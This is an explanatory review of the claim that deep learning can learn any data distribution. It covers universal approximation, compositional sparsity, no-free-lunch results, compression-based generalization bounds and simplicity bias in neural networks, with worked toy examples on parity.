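# Deep learning as a general learner of data distributions: what the claim means and where it is contested

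## What it means to learn a distribution, and what it means to learn the rule behind it

In his essay *The Intelligence Age* (23 September 2024), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that humanity had discovered "an algorithm that could really, truly learn any distribution of data". He meant deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, which underlies current chatbots, image generators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins. In the same sentence, he added a stronger claim in brackets, that the algorithm really learns the underlying "rules" that produce the data.

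Press coverage of Altman's essay mostly focused on other parts of it. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, reported the essay's forecast but left out the sentence about distributions, even though that sentence supports the forecast. Altman attributed recent progress to deep learning working and getting predictably better with scale, and he expected it to deal with the remaining problems too.

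Readers can easily miss Altman's step from "distribution" to "rules". A data distribution is the set of probabilities with which a source produces each possible item, such as an image, a sentence or an orbit. A generating rule is the process or law that produces those probabilities. Someone could know exactly how often each item turns up without knowing why. So whether Altman's sentence is true depends on which of the two a reader takes him to mean, and on what counts as learning it.

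### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. The function consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed operation to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the outcome to the next layer. "Deep" means that there are many layers. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is useless.

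Training needs samples, which are items that the source has actually produced, and a loss, which is a single number measuring how badly the network does on them. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. Write *w* for all the weights together and L(*w*) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(*w*) lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. One step of training replaces

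*w* with *w* − η∇L(*w*),

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of the samples, and a training run may take millions of steps. At no point does anyone give the network a list of candidate rules to test. If it ends up computing something about grammar or physics, that is because many small changes in that direction lowered the loss.

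A generative model is a network trained to produce new items like the samples it was trained on. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) surveys five families of these models, of which next-token models and diffusion models matter most today.

A next-token model treats an item as a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. This way of working gives up nothing in principle, because the probability of a whole sequence always equals a product of such steps:

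p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

The model writes by drawing a token from its probabilities for the next token, appending it to the text and repeating. Almost all large language models work this way. The loss for each token, measured in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, 3 bits if it was 1/8, and infinite if it was zero. Information theorists call this quantity surprise.

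Diffusion models, which are common in image generation, are trained to estimate noise. A program adds a small or large amount of random noise to a real image, and the network estimates what was added. The loss is the squared error of that estimate. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of many steps. Tewari derives the squared-error loss from a bound on the same probability-based loss that next-token models use, so both kinds of training reward a model for assigning high probability to its training data.

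### A distribution small enough to check by hand

There are 16 strings of four bits. Suppose a source produces only the ones with an even number of ones, all equally often:

0000, 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100, 1111.

A rule about whether a count of ones is even or odd is called a parity. Suppose also that the training data contain five of the eight strings (0000, 0011, 1001, 1100 and 1111) in equal numbers, and that the other three (0101, 0110 and 1010) happen to be missing.

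A model that has learned nothing gives each of the 16 strings a probability of 1/16, so its loss is log₂ 16 = 4 bits per string. A model that has memorized the five training strings gives each of them 1/5, so its loss is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits on those strings and infinite on the other three valid ones. A model that has learned the rule gives each of the eight even strings 1/8, so its loss is log₂ 8 = 3 bits on each of them, whether or not the string was in the training data.

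| Model | Loss on the 5 training strings | Loss on the 3 unseen strings | Share of output that is both valid and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned nothing | 4 bits | 4 bits | 3 in 16 |
| Stores the five strings | 2.32 bits | infinite | none |
| Has the parity rule | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 in 8 |

On training loss, the only number that gradient descent works on, the copier beats the rule. That isn't a quirk of small numbers. When data come from a distribution p and a model assigns probabilities q, the average loss is

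H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that no model can remove. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities, and it is zero only when q equals p. For fresh strings from the source, H is 3 bits, and the parity rule achieves this minimum loss, whereas for the training set H is 2.32 bits, and only a model that reproduces the training set achieves the minimum.

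Real networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so their loss is rarely infinite, but a copier that avoids zeros still generalizes poorly. If it copies a training string nine times out of ten and otherwise guesses uniformly among all 16 strings, its training loss rises only to 2.42 bits, which is still lower than the rule's. Its loss on a valid string it hasn't seen is 7.32 bits. Averaged over all eight valid strings, its loss is 4.26 bits, which is worse than the 4 bits it would get by always guessing uniformly.

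When a model predicts an even string from left to right, the rule helps only with the fourth bit. The first three bits are as random as they would be in pure noise, so even a perfect next-token model has an expected loss of 1 bit on each. Together they determine the fourth bit, which a model that has learned the rule can predict with zero loss.

Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained real networks on a larger version of this example. They used images of 36 black or white pixels, divided into groups, with an even count required in every group. With groups of four, each image is nine of the toy strings side by side. That makes 8⁹ valid images, about 134 million, and their main training set had 4,096. By the same arithmetic as before, a model that has learned nothing needs 36 bits per image, a model with the rule needs 27, and a copier needs 12. Copying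 therefore saves many more bits than in the toy case. Wang and colleagues make the general point that, on a finite set of samples, the training objective of both diffusion and next-token models leads towards the training set and away from the distribution behind it.

Yet on these simple rules, both kinds of network for a time produced valid images that were not in the training set, before they began copying training images, so the minimum of the loss doesn't determine what a network has learned when training stops. In the next-token networks, the gain from learning the rule appeared at the last bit of each group, as expected from the arithmetic.

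### Producing, scoring and identifying

"Learning a distribution" can mean learning to report the probability of a given item or learning to generate items with the right frequencies. Next-token models do both. Diffusion models generate well, but computing the probability they assign to a given image is typically intractable.

With unlimited computing power, a learner that can generate items from a distribution can also compute their probabilities, and vice versa. With realistic limits, it may be able to do only one. Tewari recounts a result by Kearns and colleagues about distributions that simple circuits of OR gates produce from random bits. An efficient algorithm can learn to generate from these distributions, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can compute the probabilities. Naor constructed the opposite case, where anyone can compute an item's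 probability from public information, but producing a new valid item requires inverting a cryptographic function, which researchers believe is infeasible without the secret key. So if "learn" means learning to generate with a feasible amount of computing, "any distribution" is too strong, and the useful debate is about distributions that occur in the world.

A model can also generate only valid strings without having learned the rule. For example, a model could fit the five training strings with a different rule, that ones come in neighbouring pairs, with the last bit counted as a neighbour of the first. Six strings satisfy this rule: the five in the training set and 0110. The model's training loss is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, better than the 3 bits of the true rule. It generates a valid string that was not in its data and never generates an invalid one, so checking its output string by string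 would reveal no errors. But it never generates 0101 or 1010, which are also valid. Nothing in the five strings favours parity over pairs, so a learner that arrives at parity must have some prior preference for it.

Learning theorists have made this gap precise. In a framework that Gold introduced in 1967, an adversary picks a language, meaning a set of strings, from a known collection and reveals its members one at a time. The learner identifies the language if, from some point on, it always names the right one. Angluin showed in 1980 which collections allow this, and her condition rules out most of the interesting ones. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) replaces identification with an easier task, in which the learner must, from some point on, produce only strings that are in the language and have not yet been revealed. The paper proves that a learner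 can do this for every countable collection of infinite languages.

One of their examples has two candidate languages, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. The adversary can show only even-length strings for as long as it chooses, and until an odd-length string appears, the learner can't be sure which language it faces. But any unseen even-length string belongs to both languages, so the learner can generate correct strings from the start.

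*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) points out that a learner can satisfy the requirement while drawing on an arbitrarily small, though still infinite, part of the language. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that covering all of the language is as hard as identifying it. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) describes a hierarchy of tasks in between, graded by how much of the language the learner must cover. These results concern what is possible in principle and don't involve gradient descent or probabilities, so they leave open which of the tasks a trained network accomplishes. They do establish that a learner can keep producing valid, novel output without ever having found the rule.

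Different processes can also produce the same distribution, and then no number of samples can tell them apart. For example, one source of four-bit strings tosses three coins and sets the fourth bit so that the number of ones is even. Another tosses four coins and discards any result with an odd number of ones. A table of the eight possible strings, each with probability 1/8, matches both sources and reaches the 3-bit floor, so it is a perfect model of the distribution. It falls short only outside that distribution, such as on five-bit strings, where the rule "an even number of ones" still applies but the table has no entries.

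### Six claims in one sentence

Altman's sentence has room for at least six claims, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the next.

1. A deep network can represent the rule, meaning that some choice of weights computes it. For four-bit parity this takes four simple units. Let unit *k* output 1 when at least *k* of the bits are ones, then take unit 1 minus unit 2 plus unit 3 minus unit 4. The result is 0 for an even count and 1 for an odd one.
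2. Gradient descent can find such weights, starting from random ones, with a feasible number of samples and steps.
3. The trained network predicts new samples from the same source. This is generalisation, and in the toy example it means a loss near 3 bits on the three unseen strings.
4. What the network has learned is the rule itself, and not a substitute such as the pairs rule or the table.
5. What it has learned holds outside the training range, on items the source would rarely or never produce. This is out-of-distribution generalisation; five-bit strings would test it.
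6. One method does this for many kinds of data, with little or no redesign for each.

What a network can represent is a mathematical question that leaves little room for opinion. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) contains both a universality result for networks trained by gradient descent and proofs of what such training cannot do. There is strong practical evidence that networks generalise to new samples, but they don't always do so. Wang and colleagues found that with groups of nine or more pixels, their diffusion networks never learned the parity rule within a million steps.

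The claim that networks learn the rule itself has prominent defenders. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, the companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that accurately predicting a physics professor's answer in an interview involves predicting the professor's unspoken reasoning about physics. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, holds that such a predictor probably contains a world model, an internal account of the states behind the data and how they change. By contrast, *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) applies the theory of generation to programming and concludes that a model only has to keep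 producing valid programs, which it can do without recovering the complete grammar of Python.

Sutskever has taken both sides on whether models can generalize beyond their training range. In the 2023 interview, he expected that a good enough network trained on ordinary people's text could extrapolate to how a far more capable person would behave, even if no such person exists. In a second interview, which Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental.

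Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, makes the boldest version of the claim about many kinds of data. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) conjectured that a classical learning algorithm, one that runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one, can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. This is narrower than "any distribution", and in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis (2026) narrows it further to "most natural systems", qualified by "maybe". His reason is that cells, mountains and orbits have stable structures that survived over time, which suggests a pattern that a network could learn. By contrast, *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) cites the apparently unbounded complexity of the world as one reason why general methods have outperformed systems with human knowledge built in, an observation it credits to the computer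 scientist Richard Sutton.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram disputes that learning of this kind could ever "solve" science. He argues that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what their rules lead to is to run them step by step. A network might then have exactly the right rule and still offer no quicker way to find the outcome.

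## What deep networks can represent

The claim that a network can represent the rule behind its data has had a proof, of a kind, since 1989. The proof needs only one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the inputs and the output. With N units, such a network computes

G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N).

The input x is a list of n numbers, each between 0 and 1. The numbers in y₁ are the weights from the inputs to the first unit, θ₁ shifts the point at which that unit switches on, and α₁ is the unit's weight in the output. The function σ is fixed and S-shaped, rising from 0 to 1. Cybenko (1989) proved in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* that for any continuous function f of these inputs and any error ε above zero, some G of this form satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x. This is the universal approximation theorem. In *Multilayer Feedforward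 Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) independently proved a broader version in which σ can have jumps. The function f can also have jumps if larger errors are allowed on a set of inputs with very small total probability.

The reason this works is easy to see with a single input. A unit with a very large weight switches on over a tiny range of inputs, so its output looks like a step. Many small steps add up to a staircase, and a fine enough staircase closely follows any continuous curve. The argument is harder with more inputs. Cybenko assumed that some continuous function could not be approximated and derived a contradiction, so his proof does not provide the weights or an estimate of N.

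The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. Cybenko set no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights, and Hornik and colleagues left open how fast the number of units must grow with the number of inputs. The theorem also gives no guarantee outside the region. For example, a network of S-shaped units can match x² to within a millionth for x between 0 and 1, but x² grows without limit as x increases, while the network's output stays bounded because each unit's output does. The theorem covers arbitrary tables as well as rules. Hornik and colleagues proved that n hidden units are enough to reproduce any n input-output pairs exactly, even if the outputs are random.

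### The cost of many inputs

There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to label the 16 four-bit strings "yes" or "no". For n-bit strings there are 2^(2ⁿ) ways, so specifying a typical labelling takes 2ⁿ bits. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) point out in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that when n exceeds 260, 2ⁿ is larger than the number of atoms in the universe. Even a small photograph has far more than 260 inputs, so any network anyone could build can represent only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings of such images.

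Continuous functions have the same problem, which mathematicians call the curse of dimensionality. Take a function of 10 inputs that is Lipschitz, meaning that there is a limit to how steeply it changes; let the limit here be 1. To know its value everywhere to within 0.1, one can divide each input's range into about 10 intervals and store one value per cell, which makes 10¹⁰ cells. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, give the general count for a network with one hidden layer as

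N of order ε^(−n/m),

where m is the number of times one can differentiate the function while keeping the derivatives continuous and bounded. Lipschitz functions behave like m = 1. Smoothness helps a great deal, since 10 inputs with m = 5 need only about ε^(−2), or 100 units at an error of 0.1. But to keep the cost down, m would have to rise in step with the number of inputs. The bound is also the best possible for any reasonable method of approximating arbitrary functions of this smoothness, so adding layers doesn't get around it. Something else about the function has to.

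### Functions built from small functions

The leading candidate is compositional sparsity. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function of d inputs compositionally sparse if one can build it from a number of smaller functions that grows at most polynomially with d (like d² or d³, say, and not like 2^d), where each smaller function depends on at most a small constant number of variables. A simple case with eight inputs is a binary tree:

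f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

Eight-bit parity has this form, with all seven small functions being the parity of two bits.

A deep network can copy the tree, with a small group of units for each h. Each group has only two inputs, so it needs about ε^(−2) units if the h's are Lipschitz. There are d − 1 groups, so the total is of order d·ε^(−2), compared with ε^(−d) for a shallow network that does not use the structure.

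| Inputs d | Error ε | Shallow, ε^(−d) | Deep and tree-shaped, d·ε^(−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 billion | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 10²⁰ | 100,000 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 10²⁰ | 2,000 |

These figures leave out constants, which can be large. The inputs must lie in a bounded region, and every h must be Lipschitz, because otherwise a tiny error in h₁ could become a huge one in h₇. With L levels, each amplifying errors by a factor of at most K, the final error is at most L·K^(L−1) times the error of each piece (Poggio, 2025, *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*). A tree over 10 inputs has four levels. If K is 2, each piece must be 32 times more accurate than the final answer, which multiplies the number of units by about 1,000. The deep count at an error of 0.1 is then closer to a million. The same steepness raises the shallow count by far more,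 because that count grows with the tenth power of the steepness.

The shallow column shows what an arbitrary function requires, but a particular compositional function may require less. Showing that depth is necessary therefore takes a proof for specific functions, which several researchers have provided. Telgarsky's example uses a function that folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half, rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0. Two units that replace negative values with zero can compute one fold. Ten folds in a row take 20 units in ten layers and produce a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. A single hidden layer of the same units needs one unit for each of the 1,023 corners.

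Multiplication is another example. Since uv = [(u + v)² − (u − v)²]/4, a network can multiply two numbers if it can square, and two units can closely approximate a square near a point where σ curves. So four units can multiply two numbers. Multiplying 32 numbers in pairs takes 31 multiplications, or 124 units. (Lin and colleagues give 160, although their own rule of four units per multiplication gives 124.) They proved that a network with a single hidden layer needs 2³² units, or about 4.3 billion, to multiply 32 numbers to arbitrary accuracy.

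On inputs of +1 and −1, however, multiplication is parity, and the gap disappears. The four-unit solution for four-bit parity extends to n units in one layer for n bits, because each unit can compare the total number of ones with a threshold. Poggio and colleagues state an exponential gap for parity as well, and cite a theorem by Håstad in the same passage. But Håstad's theorem is about shallow circuits of AND and OR gates, which can't count in this way, so the advantage of depth depends on what a single unit can compute.

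### Why every efficient program qualifies

Binary trees might seem a narrow class. Danhofer and colleagues argue that compositional sparsity is in fact very common, because they prove that every efficiently computable function has it. "Efficiently computable" means that some program computes the function in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Poggio sets out the construction:

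1. Write the inputs and outputs with a fixed number of bits.
2. Run the program on a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape of symbols and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. What a cell contains after a step depends only on a few nearby cells and on the machine's internal state before that step.
3. Draw the whole tape once for every step, one row under another. Each entry follows from a few entries in the row above, so the drawing is a circuit of small gates, typically with at most three inputs each. A polynomial number of steps gives a polynomial number of gates.
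4. Replace each gate with a few network units. A unit that outputs 1 when x + y ≥ 2 computes AND, and one that outputs 1 when x + y ≥ 1 computes OR. On zeros and ones these are exact, so no error builds up.

The resulting network has polynomial size, which is a looser guarantee than d·ε^(−2). A program that takes d³ steps becomes a network with at least d³ parts, in roughly d³ layers. The theorem also covers Wolfram's irreducible systems, but the network it provides for them goes through every step, so it saves no time.

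Language models have a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than a long computation has steps. They can carry out longer computations by writing intermediate results as tokens and reading them back. Poggio adapts a result by Malach (2023) to show that even a very simple next-token predictor can learn any efficiently computable function, given the right dataset for that function. But the dataset has to spell out the computation gate by gate, so whoever builds it must already know the program.

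### Does nature produce such functions?

Lin and colleagues offer a physical reason to expect that the functions found in real data need few parameters to represent. They work with the surprise of an item x, −ln p(x), which physicists call energy, up to a constant. In physics, it tends to be a simple polynomial of degree two to four in which only neighbouring variables interact and the same law holds everywhere.

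Their example is a microphone that records air pressure at 1,000 moments. A general polynomial of degree two in those readings has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighbouring readings interact, a few thousand coefficients remain. If the same coefficients also apply at every moment, there are only three.

Lin and colleagues argue that nature produces complicated things through chains of simple steps. About ten cosmological parameters determine the statistics of density fluctuations in the early universe. These fluctuations determine the pattern of background radiation, which combines with radio noise from our galaxy and noise from the telescope. For the Planck satellite, the stages of this chain contain roughly 10, 10⁴, 10⁸, 10⁹ and 10¹² numbers. The final data set is enormous, yet a handful of articles and software packages describe how to produce it. Lin and colleagues also proved that one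 can infer the parameters from the data by undoing the chain one stage at a time. The inference is therefore also a composition of functions, and a deep network could have a block of layers for each stage.

They note that the simple formula usually disappears if some variables of a simple system are hidden or visible only through a complicated measurement. They also expect human drawings, text and music to have more complex distributions than simple physical systems.

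Poggio and colleagues called this kind of physical argument unsatisfactory. Their theorems require each small function to have few inputs, and the chains that Lin and Tegmark describe need not meet that condition. They also objected that local rules don't guarantee that a short computation can predict the outcome. Conway's Game of Life can run any program, even though each cell's next state depends only on itself and its neighbours. They preferred a conjecture from neuroscience, that brains have mostly local wiring and people therefore ask the kinds of questions that local algorithms can answer. The later theorem about efficient programs doesn't depend on settling this dispute, but it does require that an efficient program exists for the task. That assumption is plausible for recognising a dog or continuing a sentence, since brains do both quickly.

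### From functions to distributions

So far the targets have been functions, while Altman wrote about distributions. The same results apply to distributions if we treat randomness as an input. A program that simulates a source turns random bits r into an item g(r), where g is a deterministic function. If the program is efficient, g is compositionally sparse, so a network of polynomial size can compute it. Given fresh random bits, that network produces items with the source's probabilities, up to rounding. The three-coin source of even strings has this form.

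This comes close to "any distribution of data", with "any" restricted to sources that an efficient program can simulate. But it holds only for networks that turn noise into whole items. A next-token model must instead represent the probabilities of each next token, which can be much harder. For example, a source might pick two large prime numbers at random and print their product, followed by the primes. This source is easy to simulate, but a model that predicted its output well from left to right would have to factor the product. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, no network of feasible size can do that. The difficulty goes away if the source prints the primes first. The same example limits the argument from physics, because multiplying the primes is one simple step that nobody knows how to reverse efficiently.

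### Having the right shape, and finding the right weights

The saving in the table comes from a network whose connections match the function's structure, and nobody knows that structure in advance. If an engineer had to specify it first, the theorem would explain little about learning. Poggio and colleagues reply that the match need not be exact, because the network's connections only have to include that structure. Larger networks include more structures, but they also have more weights to set.

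They also ran a small experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In a convolutional network, each unit receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, and units at different positions share the same weights. They trained one such network with weight sharing and one without. Both did much better than networks in which every unit receives input from the entire layer below. The practical benefit therefore came mainly from the small patches, a feature of the network's shape that people had chosen.

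More recent theory relies less on a designer's choices. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) covers networks in which every unit connects to the entire layer below, and nobody has to select variables beforehand. Their error shrinks with more data at a rate that depends on the largest number of inputs to any one of the functions that make up the target function.

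*Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to networks with more weights than training examples, which earlier results excluded. It limits the size of the weights instead of their number, measuring size roughly as the square root of the sum of squared weights in each layer, multiplied across all layers. For a binary tree over 16 inputs with Lipschitz constituents and an error of 0.1, the bound on this measure is about 10²⁴, again ignoring constants. Spread evenly over 17 layers, that is a factor of about 26 per layer, which is not unreasonable. For an arbitrary Lipschitz function of 16 inputs, the bound is 10⁸⁹ over 11 layers, or a factor of more than 100 million per layer.

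The results above concern only whether suitable weights exist. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) makes this point in response to Lin and colleagues, arguing that the real interest is in how networks find the functions that work. Danhofer and colleagues agree that efficient representation doesn't imply efficient learning, and they list as an open question whether gradient descent can discover the constituent functions by itself. It can't in the worst case, because encryption is efficiently computable and therefore compositionally sparse, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can learn all such functions from examples.

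## Why every learner needs assumptions, and whether simplicity is the right one

Some limits on learning hold even with unlimited computing power. The most basic one takes only counting to prove.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers functions that turn a whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. A learner sees three values, f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). The function can take any of 19 values at each of the 16 unseen inputs, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data. If f(0) is 7, the other 15 unseen inputs are still unconstrained, which leaves 19¹⁵ functions. The count is the same for every other value of f(0), so the data support all 19 predictions equally, and each is right for exactly one in 19 of the functions that fit.

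This is a no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert proved a well-known version in 1996. For yes-or-no questions, it implies that every learner gets an average of 50% of unseen cases right across all possible ways of assigning the answers.

The result also applies to distributions, because each function f defines a distribution over pairs (x, f(x)), with x chosen at random. Altman's "any distribution of data" is therefore false if taken literally. A learner that has seen every possible input is an exception, because it can store the answers, but nobody can train a network on every possible photograph or paragraph. A network's correct predictions about unseen items must come partly from its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one of the many hypotheses that fit its data equally well.

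Most people would guess that f(0) = 0, because they have the function f₁(x) = x in mind. Ebtekar and colleagues compare it with

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where one divides the result by 19 and keeps the remainder. The product is zero at all three observed inputs, so f₂ fits as well as f₁ does, but f₂(0) = 9.

The textbook advice is to choose from a small class of hypotheses, since a small class is unlikely to contain one that fits by luck. The function f₁ belongs to the class of straight lines a₁x + a₀, which has 19² = 361 members. But f₂ belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which is the same size, so size can't explain why the second class looks contrived. A general rule in favour of low-degree polynomials doesn't work either, because they do badly on the function that rounds x down to a multiple of ten, which is just as easy to describe.

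Ebtekar and colleagues show by the same count that a learner without assumptions cannot find out from earlier problems which functions tend to occur. A series of problems is itself a function, from the number of the problem to its solution, so after any number of solved problems, every possible solution to the next one is equally well supported. They apply this to evolution, using an imaginary infinite population of creatures in which each of the 19¹⁹ functions is equally common. A creature survives the day only if it answers x to that day's input x. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors get those inputs right. On the fourth day, with a new input, one in 19 survives, which is no better than chance. Selection produces creatures that can handle new inputs only if some functions were more common than others from the beginning.

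### Networks that fit random labels

Statistical learning theory makes the advice about small classes precise. If a class has low capacity, meaning roughly that it can't fit arbitrary data, the training error of every member is probably close to its error on new items. This used to be the standard explanation of why learning works.

A 2017 experiment showed that it doesn't explain deep networks. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes how Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones, so that there was nothing to learn. Popular networks still reached almost zero error on the training images, but had high error on new ones. With the true labels, they had low error on both. Removing the usual precautions against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights, made the results with true labels only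 slightly worse.

The theorem about small classes is still true, but it doesn't apply here because a class that can fit random labels is large. The part of the class that training reaches in practice isn't small either, since training in this experiment found weights that fit random labels. Among the enormous number of functions that fit the true labels, training somehow arrives at ones that also work on new images.

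### Real data have short descriptions

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues accept the no free lunch theorem but reject its averaging over all possible problems. They argue that real data have short descriptions and that networks tend to learn functions with short descriptions, so one method can work on many problems.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has a very short program. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings of a given length have a program at least k bits shorter than the string. For k = 20, that is at most one string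 in about 524,000.

No algorithm can compute K in general, but any compression gives an upper limit on it. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress labels. Someone who has the images and the network can recover each label from about as many bits as the network's loss on it. The total size of the compressed labels also includes the bits needed to describe the network. CIFAR-10 sorts photographs into ten classes, so a plain list of its labels takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits per image. For CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried, the total size was far below that of a plain list, so the labels can't be random.

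Goldblum and colleagues proved that a network cannot compress random labels overall, because describing the network takes at least as many bits as it saves on the labels. For example, a network that predicts 100 million random yes-or-no labels with an average loss of half a bit would need a description of about 50 million bits.

### The compression bound

Short descriptions matter because of a bound that Wilson (2025) presents in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

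true error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

Here K is the length of the hypothesis in bits, n is the number of training examples, and both errors are fractions between 0 and 1. The examples must be independent draws from the same source as the new items.

The proof starts with a single hypothesis chosen before seeing the data. The probability that its training error understates its true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But a learner chooses among many hypotheses, and any of them might have a low training error by luck. The proof therefore assigns each hypothesis of length K a share 2^(−K) of the total failure probability δ. In a suitable code, where no description is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most 1. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to 2^(−K)δ and solving for ε gives the square root in the bound.

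Suppose a hypothesis of one million bits, or 125 kilobytes, has a training error of 2% on 100 million examples, and let δ be 0.01. Then K ln 2 is about 693,000, and ln(1/δ) adds less than 5. Dividing the sum by 200 million gives 0.0035, and the square root is about 0.06. The true error is therefore at most about 8%, with 99% probability.

Now suppose the 100 million labels are random and the hypothesis stores them all. It needs about 100 million bits, so the square root rises to 0.59. Guessing by coin toss has an error of 0.5, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it guarantees nothing. This is the right result, because a list of random labels doesn't help predict new ones.

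The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound. A network may have far more weights than examples and still compress to a small file after training. This explains both results of the 2017 experiment, because a network that has fitted random labels can't compress to a file much smaller than the labels. Wilson reports that researchers have used this approach to obtain non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of weights.

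He concludes that a designer should give a learner a soft preference rather than restrict what it can represent. In his example, he fitted polynomials to three problems of varying difficulty, using varying amounts of data. A degree-15 polynomial with a penalty that grew with the degree of each term matched or outperformed unpenalized polynomials of both degree 2 and degree 15 at every data set size. It used the higher-degree terms only when they were needed to fit the data.

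### The ideal version, and why no computer can run it

Solomonoff induction, which Solomonoff proposed in 1964, takes the preference for short descriptions to its limit. Each program of length L starts with weight 2^(−L) and assigns a probability to the next bit of a sequence. The method predicts with the weighted average of these probabilities. After each bit, it multiplies every program's weight by the probability the program had given that bit, so programs that predict badly lose influence.

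The total loss of this method exceeds that of any program by at most L bits, where L is the program's length in bits. The average includes the program with weight 2^(−L), so it gives every sequence at least 2^(−L) times the probability the program gives it, and taking −log₂ turns that factor into L bits. If some 1,000-bit program predicts a sequence perfectly, the method's total loss is at most 1,000 bits, even if the sequence goes on forever.

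No computer can carry this out, because no algorithm can determine in general whether a given program will ever produce its next output. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no practical substitute can be universal either. For any predictor that a computer can run, another program can generate a sequence by running the predictor and always choosing as the next bit one to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor then has a loss of at least one bit at every step, even though the sequence follows a computable rule. So the claim that deep networks, or any other programs, can learn "any distribution" is too strong even when it is limited to computable sources.

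### Networks with random weights

Experiments on untrained networks support the claim that networks prefer functions with short descriptions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied the 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each of the 128 strings of seven bits. They gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up repeatedly, whereas if all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have come up twice. The probability of a function fell exponentially as its complexity increased. As a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, they applied a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, a common method for shrinking files, to each function's list of 128 answers.

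To test whether the simplicity bias is what makes networks generalise, Mingard and colleagues varied it. In networks whose units apply an S-shaped function, drawing the initial weights from a wider range weakens the bias. They trained networks with a strong and a weakened bias on 64 of the strings until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit such a training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance. On simple target functions, the networks with the weakened bias did much worse than those with the strong one. On very complex targets, both did badly. Widening the range of initial weights also hurt performance on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

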